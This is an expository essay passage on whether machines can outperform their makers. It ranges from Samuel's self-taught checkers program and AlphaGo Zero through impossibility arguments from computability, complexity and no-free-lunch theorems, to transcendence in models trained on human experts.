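### How the program changed its weights

To improve the weights, the program needed a way to detect wrong scores, but its only measure of a good position was the same formula it was adjusting. Samuel got around this by comparing an early score with a later one. Looking ahead makes even a crude formula more reliable, because it shows whether a vague advantage leads to captured pieces. If the program scored a position at 4, and a move later a search ahead gave 10, the first score was probably too low.

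For each feature, the program kept a running average of how well its contribution agreed with these corrections. If a feature had pointed in the same direction as the correction, it got a mark of +1, and otherwise −1. The new average was

*C*ₙ = *C*ₙ₋₁ + (mark − *C*ₙ₋₁) ÷ *N*

where *N* was 16 at first and rose in steps to 256, so that a well-established average changed more slowly. With an average of 0.5 and *N* at 16, agreement raises the average to about 0.53 and disagreement lowers it to about 0.41. The features with the highest averages got the largest weights. If one feature had an average of 0.6 and another 0.25, their weights were in the ratio 4 to 1, and if an average became negative, the program reversed the sign of the weight. After every move the feature with the lowest average got a black mark, and after eight of these the program sent it to the back of the reserve list.

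This resembles Whitworth's way of making flat plates without a flat plate to copy, and it has a similar weakness, because scores can agree with each other and still be useless. Samuel noted that a formula that only counted the squares on the board would never need correcting, since that number doesn't change. The fixed piece advantage prevented this. The program could learn how to win on its own, but Samuel had to define what counted as doing well.

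The program practiced by playing against itself as two players, which Samuel called Alpha and Beta. During each game, Alpha changed its weights while Beta kept its own fixed. If Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's formula. If Alpha lost three times, the program treated this as a sign that Alpha's changes were not working and set Alpha's largest weight to zero.

One game is poor evidence, though. If Alpha is slightly worse than Beta and wins 45 percent of their games, a one-game test would promote the worse player almost half the time, and distinguishing the two with much confidence would take about 400 games. Samuel noticed the problem and later required Alpha to win a majority of games before its formula replaced Beta's.

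### Did the program beat its author?

The first series of practice games was erratic. Alpha won 16 games against Beta and lost 12, and at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point. Some fairly good amateurs who played the program midway through called it tricky but beatable. By the end, people described its play as better than average. In a second series, after Samuel made the learning more stable, Alpha won 18 games, lost 4 and drew 6.

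In the paper's summary, Samuel makes the stronger claim that a computer can learn to play a better game than the person who wrote the program, after only 8 or 10 hours of play. He gives no score in the summary for games against himself, and "better than average" doesn't show that the program outplayed him, since he might have been better still.

In *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication), reports that after about a day of practice the machine beat Samuel fairly consistently for a considerable period. He adds that Samuel was no expert at checkers and was able to beat the machine again after some more instruction and practice.

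This is second-hand evidence without a table of results, but it agrees with what Samuel claimed. Samuel wasn't hard to beat, so the program's achievement was small. The program was bad at finishing games, and after the first 28 practice games it still couldn't win with two kings against one in a corner of the board. In a follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel reported that an improved version still couldn't outplay masters.

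The ceiling premise still fails, because it covers all makers, including those who are mediocre at checkers. Samuel later recovered, but for a time he was a weaker player than his program.

### Wiener and Samuel disagree in *Science*

Wiener (1960) rejects the popular idea that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a lecture published in *Science* that May, he uses Samuel's program as evidence that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers." He argues that they may be both effective and dangerous as a result.

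He says the checkers machines became markedly better than their programmer after 10 to 20 hours, and that their opponents found them original in both their tactics and how they weighted the features of a position. He allows that people may always be able to understand a machine's behaviour eventually. But a machine acts much faster than people think, so they may understand it only after the damage is done. This matters most when a machine pursues a badly chosen goal.

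Samuel replied in September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces part of his answer. He insists that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions the machine seems to have are, in his view, the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer laid down. Samuel thought anyone who denied this must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

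Samuel, whose program had outplayed him, hadn't changed his mind about the program when he wrote this a year later. He was denying that it had purposes of its own, which it doesn't need to play checkers well. Wiener's claim about performance and Samuel's claim about intentions can therefore both be true.

Wiener later came close to combining them. In *God and Golem*, he grants that in one sense the designer built all the machine's unexpected intelligence into it. He denies only that Samuel had foreseen all its new habits, since otherwise Samuel would have had no difficulty in beating it. That inference holds only if the machine can be beaten, because a player who can predict every reply of a perfect opponent may still have no way to win. Samuel eventually proved that his machine could be beaten, so the inference holds in this case.

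Wiener and Samuel continued to disagree about the danger. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on an earlier article by Wiener and recalled that in 1952 Wiener had seen no great harm in computers. Wiener then thought that their only dangers were those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", which is close to the inherited-flaw conclusion. Samuel considered Wiener's later fears an almost paranoid obsession. Their disagreement was about what machines might do to people, so how well the checkers program played has little bearing on it.

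### AlphaGo Zero

A sceptic could still say that much of the skill in Samuel's program was his own, because he wrote the list of features. He wanted the program to invent its own, but reported in 1959 that nobody had found a satisfactory way to do this. He also used published games between masters to test different scoring formulas.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program from the company DeepMind that learned Go without a list of features or any human games. Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory, and it has far more possible positions than checkers or chess. DeepMind's earlier program, AlphaGo, had learned partly from games between strong human players, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

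DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go, including how to score a finished game, and the fact that a position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections. The team also chose the form of the model, wrote the method for searching ahead and supplied a lot of computing power. The model's parameters started out random, so its first moves made no sense.

For any position, the model produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate *v* of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The program used these to explore promising lines of play, running 1,600 simulations before each move. The search usually found better moves than the model had suggested by itself, so training adjusted the model towards the moves that the search preferred and towards the actual result of the game. Apart from a term that discourages very large parameters, the quantity that training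 reduced was

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*

Here *z* is the actual result, *p* is the model's probability for each move, and *π* is the proportion of the search that went to that move. If the model's estimate was 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first part is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. If the estimate was 0.8, it is 0.04. The second part is smallest when the model's probabilities match the search's. A better model improves the next search, which gives the model something better to learn from. Samuel had used the same idea when he corrected an early score by looking further ahead.

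| | Samuel's program | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the game | From Samuel | From DeepMind |
| Method of looking ahead | From Samuel | From DeepMind |
| Measure of success in learning | Mainly the piece advantage, which Samuel fixed | The result of the game |
| Features of a position | Selected by the program from Samuel's list | Learned |
| Weights | Learned | Learned |

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself over three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. During training, it rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that human players had worked out over centuries, and later favored some variations that people hadn't known. DeepMind also trained a similar model to imitate human experts. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but was a much weaker player.

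After 40 days of training, a larger version of AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master. Master had beaten the world's top-ranked player in 2017, and at the same event AlphaGo beat a team of five professionals who discussed their moves. AlphaGo Zero was therefore very likely better than any human player, though the evidence is indirect because its published matches were against other programs.

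The makers in this case included better players than Samuel. Fan Hui, who co-wrote the paper, was a professional and three-time European champion who had lost 5–0 to an early version of AlphaGo in 2015. AlphaGo Zero also came fairly close to meeting Ashby's stricter condition that the machine should win by judgement instead of by calculating further ahead. When the researchers turned off the search and played the move the model rated highest, it had a rating of 3,055, against 3,144 for the version that beat Fan. On the usual rating formula, it would win about 37 percent of games against that version without looking ahead.

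### AlphaZero

DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, used nearly the same method for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). The team again supplied the rules, the form of the model and the search, along with 5,000 specialised processors to generate practice games. After nine hours of training at chess, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. It won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. Stockfish used a scoring formula that people had refined over many years. It examined about 60 million positions a second and AlphaZero about 60,000, so AlphaZero can't have won by examining more positions.

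Even so, AlphaZero wasn't perfect. It lost six games, and it very probably could have avoided losing at least one of them. Nobody can count its mistakes directly, because nobody knows what perfect play in chess looks like. In checkers, a team under Jonathan Schaeffer proved in 2007 that neither side can force a win from the opening position. A program that uses the proof is guaranteed never to lose, a guarantee nobody can give for AlphaZero at chess.

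### Cause, credit and performance

Samuel's principle that nothing comes out that wasn't put in holds for AlphaGo Zero if it means that everything the program did was caused by the rules, the code, the hardware and the random numbers. Anyone who could repeat the training with the same random numbers and order of steps would get the same player. But the principle is false if it means that somebody had to put in the knowledge of how to play Go well, because the program found corner variations that no human knew, and so nobody at DeepMind could have put them in.

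As with the crane, who deserves the credit is a separate question from which performs better. In athletics, a 100 metres time doesn't count as a record if the tailwind was stronger than 2 metres per second, because some of the credit belongs to the wind, but the runner still reached the line in that time. Similarly, even if Samuel deserves all the credit for his program and the computer deserves none, the program still beat him, and his credit is for building something better at checkers than he was.

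Who caused a program's behavior, and who deserves credit for it, therefore doesn't show that a program can't be better than its makers, unless we add the old principle that an effect can't be better than its cause. Without that principle, a program is no more limited by its programmer having caused everything it did than a child is by parents and teachers having caused everything the child became.

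A better objection is that Samuel could have followed his own instructions by hand. With enough paper, he could have scored each position and worked backwards as the program did, and he would have played exactly as well. But the program spent about 30 seconds on a move and took about 9 milliseconds to make and score each position, so it could consider at most about 3,000 positions. At two minutes per position, Samuel would have needed up to 100 hours for a single move, and a comparison of skill at a game normally includes a time limit. He would also have needed the right weights, which he didn't know until the program found them.

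## Proposed proofs that a machine cannot surpass its makers

Samuel's checkers program and AlphaGo Zero both outplayed people who had made them, so no sound proof can establish the ceiling premise in full. A proof could still establish a narrower limit, perhaps on general intelligence. Several writers have tried to derive such a limit from results in mathematics and computer science. Most of these results are correct, and the difficulty is usually in inferring the ceiling from them. Depending on the proof, the maker may be a machine that builds other machines, a single programmer, or everyone whose behaviour a system learns from.

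### Von Neumann's puzzle about machines that build machines

In a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, John von Neumann observed that a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts, and he gave a reason to expect the same of every machine that builds something. If machine A builds machine B, A must contain a complete description of B, along with parts that read the description and carry out the work. A therefore seems more complicated than B, and each generation of machines should be simpler than the one before.

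Von Neumann noted that living things plainly don't follow this rule. Organisms have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods evolution has produced more complicated ones. He then worked out how a machine could do the same, using four components:

- a *universal constructor*, which reads a description of any machine from a tape and builds that machine from a supply of parts
- a copier, which duplicates any tape
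- a controller, which operates the other two and puts the new tape into the new machine
- a tape that describes the constructor, the copier and the controller

The controller first has the constructor follow the tape, which produces a second constructor, copier and controller. It then has the copier duplicate the tape and puts the duplicate into the new machine, which is now identical to the original.

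The machine uses the tape twice, once as instructions to follow and once as an object to copy, so the tape doesn't have to describe itself. If it did, it would need a description of the description, and so on without end. Cells use DNA in much the same way, although von Neumann gave his lecture five years before Watson and Crick published its structure.

A machine of this kind can also build something more complicated than itself. If the tape describes the three working parts plus an extra device, a machine without the device will build one that has it. Von Neumann added that a random change to the tape could alter the extra device, and the offspring would pass the change on. He concluded that machines below a threshold of complication can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complicated as themselves or more so.

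One could object that a constructor with a long tape isn't simpler than its product, because the tape contains the product's whole design. That is fair if the tape counts as part of the constructor. But nobody needs to have written the whole tape, since random changes can lengthen it and selection can keep the useful ones. Even if every machine built only simpler machines, the simpler machine might still be better at its job. For example, a pocket calculator is much simpler than the factory that made it but multiplies much better.

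### Perfect chess from a short program

The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proposed an exact measure of complexity in the 1960s. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols, written *K*, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have a very low complexity, because the short program "print 0 a million times" produces them. For a record of a million coin tosses, almost certainly no program much shorter than the record itself prints it. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs more than 10 bits shorter than that, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can be shortened by that much.

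If a program *p* with input *y* prints the string *x*, then

*K*(*x*) ≤ *K*(*p*) + *K*(*y*) + *c*

where *c* is a constant that depends on the programming language. (This version assumes a language in which every program marks its own end.) To prove it, take the shortest descriptions of *p* and *y* and add an instruction to run one on the other. The combination prints *x*, so the shortest program for *x* can't be any longer.

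A computer's output can't contain more information than its program and data, apart from a small constant, and people supplied both. This seems to imply that the computer can't know anything its makers didn't.

Chess shows why that doesn't follow. The rules take up a few pages, and a programmer can turn them into a short program that lists every legal move, every reply to each, and so on until every possible game ends. Every game must end because the current rules declare a draw after 75 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. The program scores the finished games as wins, draws and losses, then works backwards to find the best move, as Samuel's program did from the positions it reached. Given unlimited time, it plays perfect chess, even if its author plays badly.

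Nobody could wait for the program to finish, because there are about 10¹²⁰ possible chess games, according to a 1950 estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. But Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on running time, so the example is a fair test of the bound. A table of the best move in each of the roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions would be too large for any library, yet its complexity is at most that of the short program that could print it. The table's complexity is probably lower than that of 10,000 random digits, which take about 4 kilobytes to store.

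The bound therefore applies to the length of the output's shortest description, not to the output's quality. A million coin tosses would add about a million bits of complexity to a chess program but, as Bigelow and Wiesner pointed out to Ashby, no knowledge of chess. The bound would give people an advantage over their programs only if people knew all the consequences of what they had written, which Turing had already denied. In practice a program also has to find good moves quickly, and AlphaZero did so without searching every game.

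### Search when every problem is equally likely

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published their *no-free-lunch theorem* for search, a proof that no search method is better than any other on average across all possible problems.

Suppose each of three boxes may or may not contain a prize, and all eight possible arrangements are equally likely. A searcher who opens one box at a time finds a prize at the first attempt in four arrangements, at the second in two and at the third in one. The remaining arrangement has no prizes. The order in which she opens the boxes makes no difference, even if she lets the contents of one box determine which she opens next.

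In general, for any two search methods *a* and *b* that never try the same option twice,

Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *b*)

where each sum runs over every possible assignment *f* of values to the options, *m* is the number of options tried, and *d* is the sequence of values found.

Now suppose that whoever filled the boxes always started from the right. Only four arrangements are possible: no prizes, one on the right, two on the right, or three. When there is a prize, a searcher who starts from the right finds one at the first attempt, while a searcher who starts from the left needs two attempts on average. The theorem no longer applies, because the problems have a pattern and one method suits it.

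The theorem is a weak argument for a ceiling on machines because it applies to people too. A human searcher has no advantage over a machine when all eight arrangements are equally likely, so an average over all possible problems can't rank people above their machines. The theorem does rule out a method that beats every other method on every possible problem, but a machine could surpass people at every problem they care about without using such a method.

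The theorem also has exceptions. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists no-free-lunch results for search and learning, but also "free lunches" in continuous spaces and in coevolution, where candidates develop by competing with one another. Wolpert and Macready themselves proved in 2005 that when players train against each other to produce a champion, some methods are better than others even on average over all possible games. Samuel's program and AlphaGo Zero both trained through self-play.

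In 2009 William Dembski, a defender of intelligent design, and the engineer Robert Marks went further than the no-free-lunch theorem, arguing that whatever makes a search better than chance must have come from somewhere. If a blind search succeeds with probability *p* and an assisted one with probability *q*, they call log₂(*q* ÷ *p*) the *active information* in the assistance. A burglar who gets one guess at the safe with a million codes has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of opening it. If he knows the first three digits, his chance is 1 in 1,000, so those digits supply log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, of active information.

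Their *conservation of information* is about the search for a good search method. Under their assumptions, the probability that a method chosen blindly is at least as good as the assisted one is at most *p* ÷ *q*. For the safe, that limit is 1 in 1,000. Finding such a method by luck and then using it to open the safe is therefore no easier than guessing the code directly. If this holds for machines, a successful program's advantage must have come from its programmers.

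The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion that a good method is hard to find assumes that no method or problem is more likely than another. The mathematician Olle Häggström criticised this assumption in 2007, in a reply to Dembski's use of the no-free-lunch theorem against evolution. If every assignment of fitness to DNA sequences were equally likely, an animal with one mutation would have no better chance of survival than an animal with a random sequence. Real mutants usually survive, because similar sequences tend to have similar effects. A method that makes small changes and keeps the improvements works well in such cases, and a programmer can choose it without knowing the solution to any particular problem.

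The information also doesn't have to come from the programmer. A burglar who hears each dial click learns the combination from the safe. Dembski and Marks may be right, as Ashby also held, that a search can't do better than chance without information, but a machine can collect that information after its makers have built it.

### A question that no machine can always answer

Some limits do apply to every machine. In 1936 Turing showed that, for some kinds of questions, no single procedure can find the correct answer in every case. The best-known example today is the *halting problem*, which asks whether a given program will stop or run forever.

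It can be hard to tell whether even a short program will ever stop. For example, a program could check 4, 6, 8 and every later even number in turn, and stop if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. It will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and nobody has proved or disproved that conjecture since it was proposed in 1742.

To prove that no machine can answer every such question, suppose that somebody has written a program, Checker, that can. Given any program and any input, Checker always answers correctly whether that program will stop on that input. A programmer could then use Checker to write another program, Contrary, which works like this:

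1. Contrary receives the text of a program and uses Checker to find out whether that program stops when its input is its own text.
2. If Checker's answer is yes, Contrary runs forever.
3. If Checker's answer is no, Contrary stops.

When Contrary is given its own text, it runs forever if Checker answers that it will stop, and stops if Checker answers that it will run forever. Checker is wrong in both cases, so no program like Checker can exist.

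The proof rules out perfection in one respect, but it doesn't depend on the makers' faults, because even an infallible engineer couldn't write Checker. It therefore supports the some-flaw conclusion for any machine that has to answer every halting question, but not the flaw premise.

The proof that no program can solve the halting problem doesn't prevent a machine from surpassing people at halting questions. A machine could run each program for a billion steps, answer yes if it stops and guess no if it doesn't. It would sometimes be wrong, but it would probably beat any unaided person on a thousand randomly chosen programs. A more cautious machine could answer only when it has seen the program stop, so it would never give a wrong answer but would often give none.

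The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that people are superior to machines. For any machine that proves statements of arithmetic and never contradicts itself, there is a true statement it can't prove, and Lucas thought a person could see that this statement was true. But people may contradict themselves too, and a person can be sure the statement is true only if she knows that the machine never contradicts itself, which may be very hard to establish for a complicated machine.

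Turing had discussed this kind of objection in 1948, in *Intelligent Machinery*. He replied that it assumes the machine must never make mistakes, which intelligence does not require. His example was a story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss as a schoolboy. Asked to add 15 + 18 + 21 + … + 54, or something like it, Gauss immediately wrote down 483. He had presumably noticed that the numbers are evenly spaced. There are 14 of them with an average of 34.5, so their sum is 14 × 34.5 = 483.

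Turing then imagined giving the class several sums of evenly spaced numbers, followed by one that begins 23 + 34 + 45 and goes up in elevens to 199, except that the ninth number is 112 instead of 111. Gauss might not notice and would then answer 1,887. A less intelligent pupil, adding the numbers one at a time, would be more likely to get the correct answer, 1,888. Gauss would still be far better at sums than his classmates, and the shortcut that made him better would have caused the mistake.

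### Do engineers have to understand what they build?

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that nobody can build an *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a single system with the full range of human intellectual abilities. The computer scientist Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reviews their book and sets out their argument. Its main steps are:

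1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
3. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour.
4. No mathematical model can predict a complex system in this way.
5. So nobody can engineer human-level intelligence, or anything beyond it.

A complex system, in their sense, is one whose behaviour depends on more than its last step or two, and which loses information if we average it over time and space. Conversation seems to fit this description. A joke may depend on something a friend said an hour earlier, and averaging conversations would not help us understand it.

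Rapaport thinks that line 4 conflates two meanings of "cannot". The word may mean that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems, or that no method could ever exist. Landgrebe and Smith need the stronger claim, but much of their evidence is about the failures of present methods. They say they mean mathematical impossibility and give the halting problem as an example. Rapaport replies that their claim, unlike the unsolvability of the halting problem, has not been proved. Landgrebe and Smith also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, but nobody has identified a law that rules out AGI the way known laws of physics rule out perpetual motion.

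Landgrebe and Smith consider the possibility of new mathematics, but argue that it would have to be more far-reaching than the invention of calculus. They cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out such a revolution. Rapaport objects that the opinions of two great physicists are not a proof. Hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined the calculus that their descendants invented.

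A stronger argument for line 4 is that small errors in a model of a complex system grow exponentially, so an approximate model soon departs from reality. This is a serious obstacle to predicting what a particular brain will do next week, but less clearly one to building something with the same abilities. For example, a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, soon becomes unpredictable for the same reason, yet anyone with two rods and two hinges can build another that swings just as wildly.

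The more important mistake is in line 2. Rapaport distinguishes emulating a brain, which means reproducing how it works in detail, from simulating what it does, which allows any method that gives the right results. Most AI researchers want only the results. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark, "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Landgrebe and Smith themselves give steam engines and computers as examples of systems too complex to model fully, yet engineers build both.

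The game-playing programs in the previous section support this, since nobody at DeepMind had a mathematical model of how Lee Sedol chose his moves. The makers had to understand the rules of the game and the training method, but not how the finished program would evaluate a position.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that training fails for language too. They argue that conversations vary too much for any source to supply adequate examples, and that it would be impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a network to respond appropriately to any conversation as a whole. Rapaport suggested in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably does respond this way, though he agrees with them that it doesn't understand what it produces.

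Much depends on how strictly one reads "any conversation". Landgrebe and Smith warn that an inadequate model might answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question, or miss a pun. People do both, so if a single failure disqualifies a machine, it disqualifies people too. If it doesn't, an imperfect model may be good enough. Landgrebe and Smith similarly want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, whereas Rapaport would ask whether they have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. Their argument may show that a machine can't be a perfect copy of a brain, but it doesn't need to be one to surpass its makers.

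### A theorem about learning to behave like people

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition through machine learning is *intractable*, meaning that the resources it needs grow too quickly for anyone to do it in practice. The makers here are the engineer who trains the system and the people whose behaviour supplies the examples.

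Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, *n*, and intractable otherwise. At a billion steps a second, a method that takes *n*³ steps solves a problem of size 100 in a thousandth of a second, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 40 trillion years.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has much better conditions than any real engineer. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution *D*, which pairs situations with things that people might do in them. The examples contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit, such that

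Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| ÷ |*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

Here *s* is a situation that takes up to *n* bits to describe, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of those a person might show in *s*. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them are human-like in each situation. A program that chose at random would be right 1 percent of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program only has to beat that by a small margin *ε*, which may shrink as situations become more complicated, but not too fast. With *n* = 100 and a margin of 1 ÷ *n*², it would have to be right 1.01 percent of the time. She doesn't have to succeed on every attempt.

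The proof uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives examples that each pair a string of bits with a label, 0 or 1. The solver is also promised that either a short, efficient program predicts the label perfectly from the string, or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which is true. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is *NP-hard*. Most computer scientists believe, though no one has proved, that NP-hard problems are intractable.

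Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for her own task. She could apply it to the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance, test the resulting program on fresh examples, repeat this enough times, and keep the best program. If that program did noticeably better than chance, a perfect predictor must exist, and if not, one almost certainly doesn't. She would have solved an intractable problem quickly, so she can't have had a fast method.

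Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human-like only until somebody tests it properly. They accept that machines can play chess, which has fixed rules and a fixed board. But they apply their conclusion to the mind as a whole and also to language, reasoning and perception, because people can use these abilities in an unlimited range of situations.

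Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, accepts that some learning problem is intractable but denies that it is the one Dr. Ingenia faces. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce her task with *D* as a distribution of human behaviour, but their proof allows *D* to be any distribution from which a computer can draw examples efficiently. A method that learned only human behaviour would therefore not help solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and the proof would not reach its contradiction. The proof establishes only that no fast method learns every such distribution, and computer scientists have known for decades that some functions are easy to compute but too hard to learn from examples.

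Guerzhoy tests the reasoning on easier tasks. Suppose the examples are pictures, each labeled by whether its average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The proof uses no facts about people, so it would also apply to these pictures and imply that no machine can learn to tell bright ones from dark ones, which is plainly false. The same reasoning would rule out learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known test collection, but a neural network learned to do this in 2012.

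The network succeeded partly because its design suited natural images. Guerzhoy calls this an *inductive bias*, a built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. It corresponds to opening the boxes from the right. Human behaviour also has a lot of structure. Chess players make legal moves, and people rarely utter random strings of letters. No one knows whether this structure is enough to make human behaviour learnable, but a proof that human behaviour can't be learned would have to take the structure into account.

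Van Rooij and colleagues could try to repair the proof by pointing out that people with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm, so their behaviour must include some functions that are too hard to learn. Guerzhoy doubts this repair would work. Learning may become much easier if the examples include the steps written on paper, and if they don't, the problem may become impossible for uninteresting reasons. For example, neither a machine nor another person could learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key.

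I find Guerzhoy's objection to the published proof convincing, though he says he hasn't shown the opposite, that machines can learn human behaviour.

Even if the proof were repaired, it would limit how closely a machine can resemble people, not how well it can perform. DeepMind's program that imitated expert Go players showed that the two are different.

In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij and Guest maintain that systems built in months or years can't realistically have people's general abilities. Radboud University's announcement of the article quotes van Rooij's warning that researchers can't rely on AI "as if it's a cheat code". That may be good advice for psychologists whether or not the theorem holds. But if the claim about general abilities rests on the theorem, Guerzhoy's objection applies to it too.

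### Billions of brains and no greater one

In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, François Chollet claims that a human brain on its own can't design an intelligence greater than itself. His main evidence is that billions of people have lived and none has done it.

The record is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of those billions lived before there were computers, and very few of the rest ever tried to build an intelligent machine. In 1902 it was equally true that nobody had ever built a working powered aeroplane. The words "on its own" also matter a great deal, since airliners exist even though no single person has ever built one without other people's tools and discoveries.

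Chollet would agree with that last point. He thinks that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions, and he expects civilisation as a whole to create superhuman AI eventually. But he doubts that there will be an *intelligence explosion*, in which a machine slightly smarter than people designs a smarter one, which designs a smarter one still, so that progress becomes very rapid. He thinks a better brain would soon be limited by its surroundings. He also appeals to the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that there is no general intelligence, only intelligence suited to particular problems.

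Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long warned about such an explosion, published a reply the same year. He answered the appeal to the theorem by saying that the real universe is highly ordered, unlike a random choice from all possible ones. He noted that people have walked on the Moon even though human brains did not evolve to build rockets. He also argued that surroundings can't explain everything, because chimpanzees don't become scientists when they live among people. Civilisation may explain much of what people can do, but they also need brains that can make use of it.

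Yudkowsky's reply makes it more plausible that a better brain would make a large difference, but it doesn't show how fast machines could improve themselves. He and Chollet agree that people can build something more intelligent than any one person, but disagree about what would happen afterwards.

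## Machines trained on human work

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games, so a defender of the ceiling premise could set it aside as a special case. Language models learn mostly by imitation, and their makers, in this argument, are mainly the people whose work they imitate. A perfect imitator would write as people do, mistakes included, so the defender could argue that a model trained to imitate people can at best equal them.

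This is the strongest modern form of the ceiling premise, because it relies on what training aims at rather than on a general law about causes. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, also worry about the limits of imitation. They wrote that in mathematics, coding and science, "the knowledge extracted from human data is rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*). They want AI systems to learn from their own experience instead.

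### Why a perfect imitator never beats the best expert

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a version of the claim. They imagine *k* experts who each supply an equal share of the training examples. In any situation *x*, such as a chess position, expert *i* gives the answer *y* with probability *f*ᵢ(*y* | *x*). The model doesn't know which expert an example came from. With unlimited data and no limit on what it can represent, it learns the average of the experts:

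*f*(*y* | *x*) = [*f*₁(*y* | *x*) + … + *f*ₖ(*y* | *x*)] ÷ *k*

If a model trained on experts' answers gives each answer as often as the experts did, its expected score is the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's. If three experts score 50, 60 and 70, the model's expected score is 60, which is lower than the best expert's.

Zhang and colleagues use the word *transcendence* for a model scoring higher than every expert whose output it was trained on. They prove that this can't happen if the model gives each answer as often as the experts did on average, and every expert is equally likely to have supplied the training example in every situation. If either condition fails, the model can sometimes outscore them all.

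### Picking the likeliest answer

Engineers can make a language model favour the more likely choices for its next word by lowering a setting called the *temperature*. The usual method is to raise every probability to the power 1/*τ*, where *τ* is the temperature, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a chess model gives a good move a probability of 60 percent and a bad move 40 percent. At a temperature of 1, it plays the moves at those rates. At 0.5 it plays the good move 69 percent of the time, and at 0.1 about 98 percent. Close to zero, it almost always plays the move with the highest probability.

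Suppose a model learns from three players, Anna, Ben and Chloe, who each go wrong in a different position.

| | Anna | Ben | Chloe | Model at temperature 1 | Model near temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | Wrong | Right | Right | Right two times in three | Right |
| Position 2 | Right | Wrong | Right | Right two times in three | Right |
| Position 3 | Right | Right | Wrong | Right two times in three | Right |
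| Score | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 on average | 3 |

At temperature 1, the model does no better than the players, as the proof implies. At a temperature near zero, it always plays the most common move, so it beats all three players even though it was trained only on their games. Zhang and colleagues point out that a low temperature works as a majority vote among the experts, much like von Neumann's vote among unreliable parts.

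In a fourth position, Anna and Ben make the same mistake and Chloe plays correctly. Here the model is right a third of the time at temperature 1, but always wrong near temperature 0. Its low-temperature score is now 3 out of 4, the same as Chloe's, so it no longer beats the best player.

A model can surpass the person it learned from, even if it learned from only one. For example, a chess player might know the best move in every position but carelessly play a random legal move one time in ten. The best move would still be by far the most common in her games, so a model trained on them that always picked the most likely move would play perfectly. This works only because her mistakes are random. If she fell for the same trap every time, the model would learn to fall for it too.

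### Learning chess from weak players

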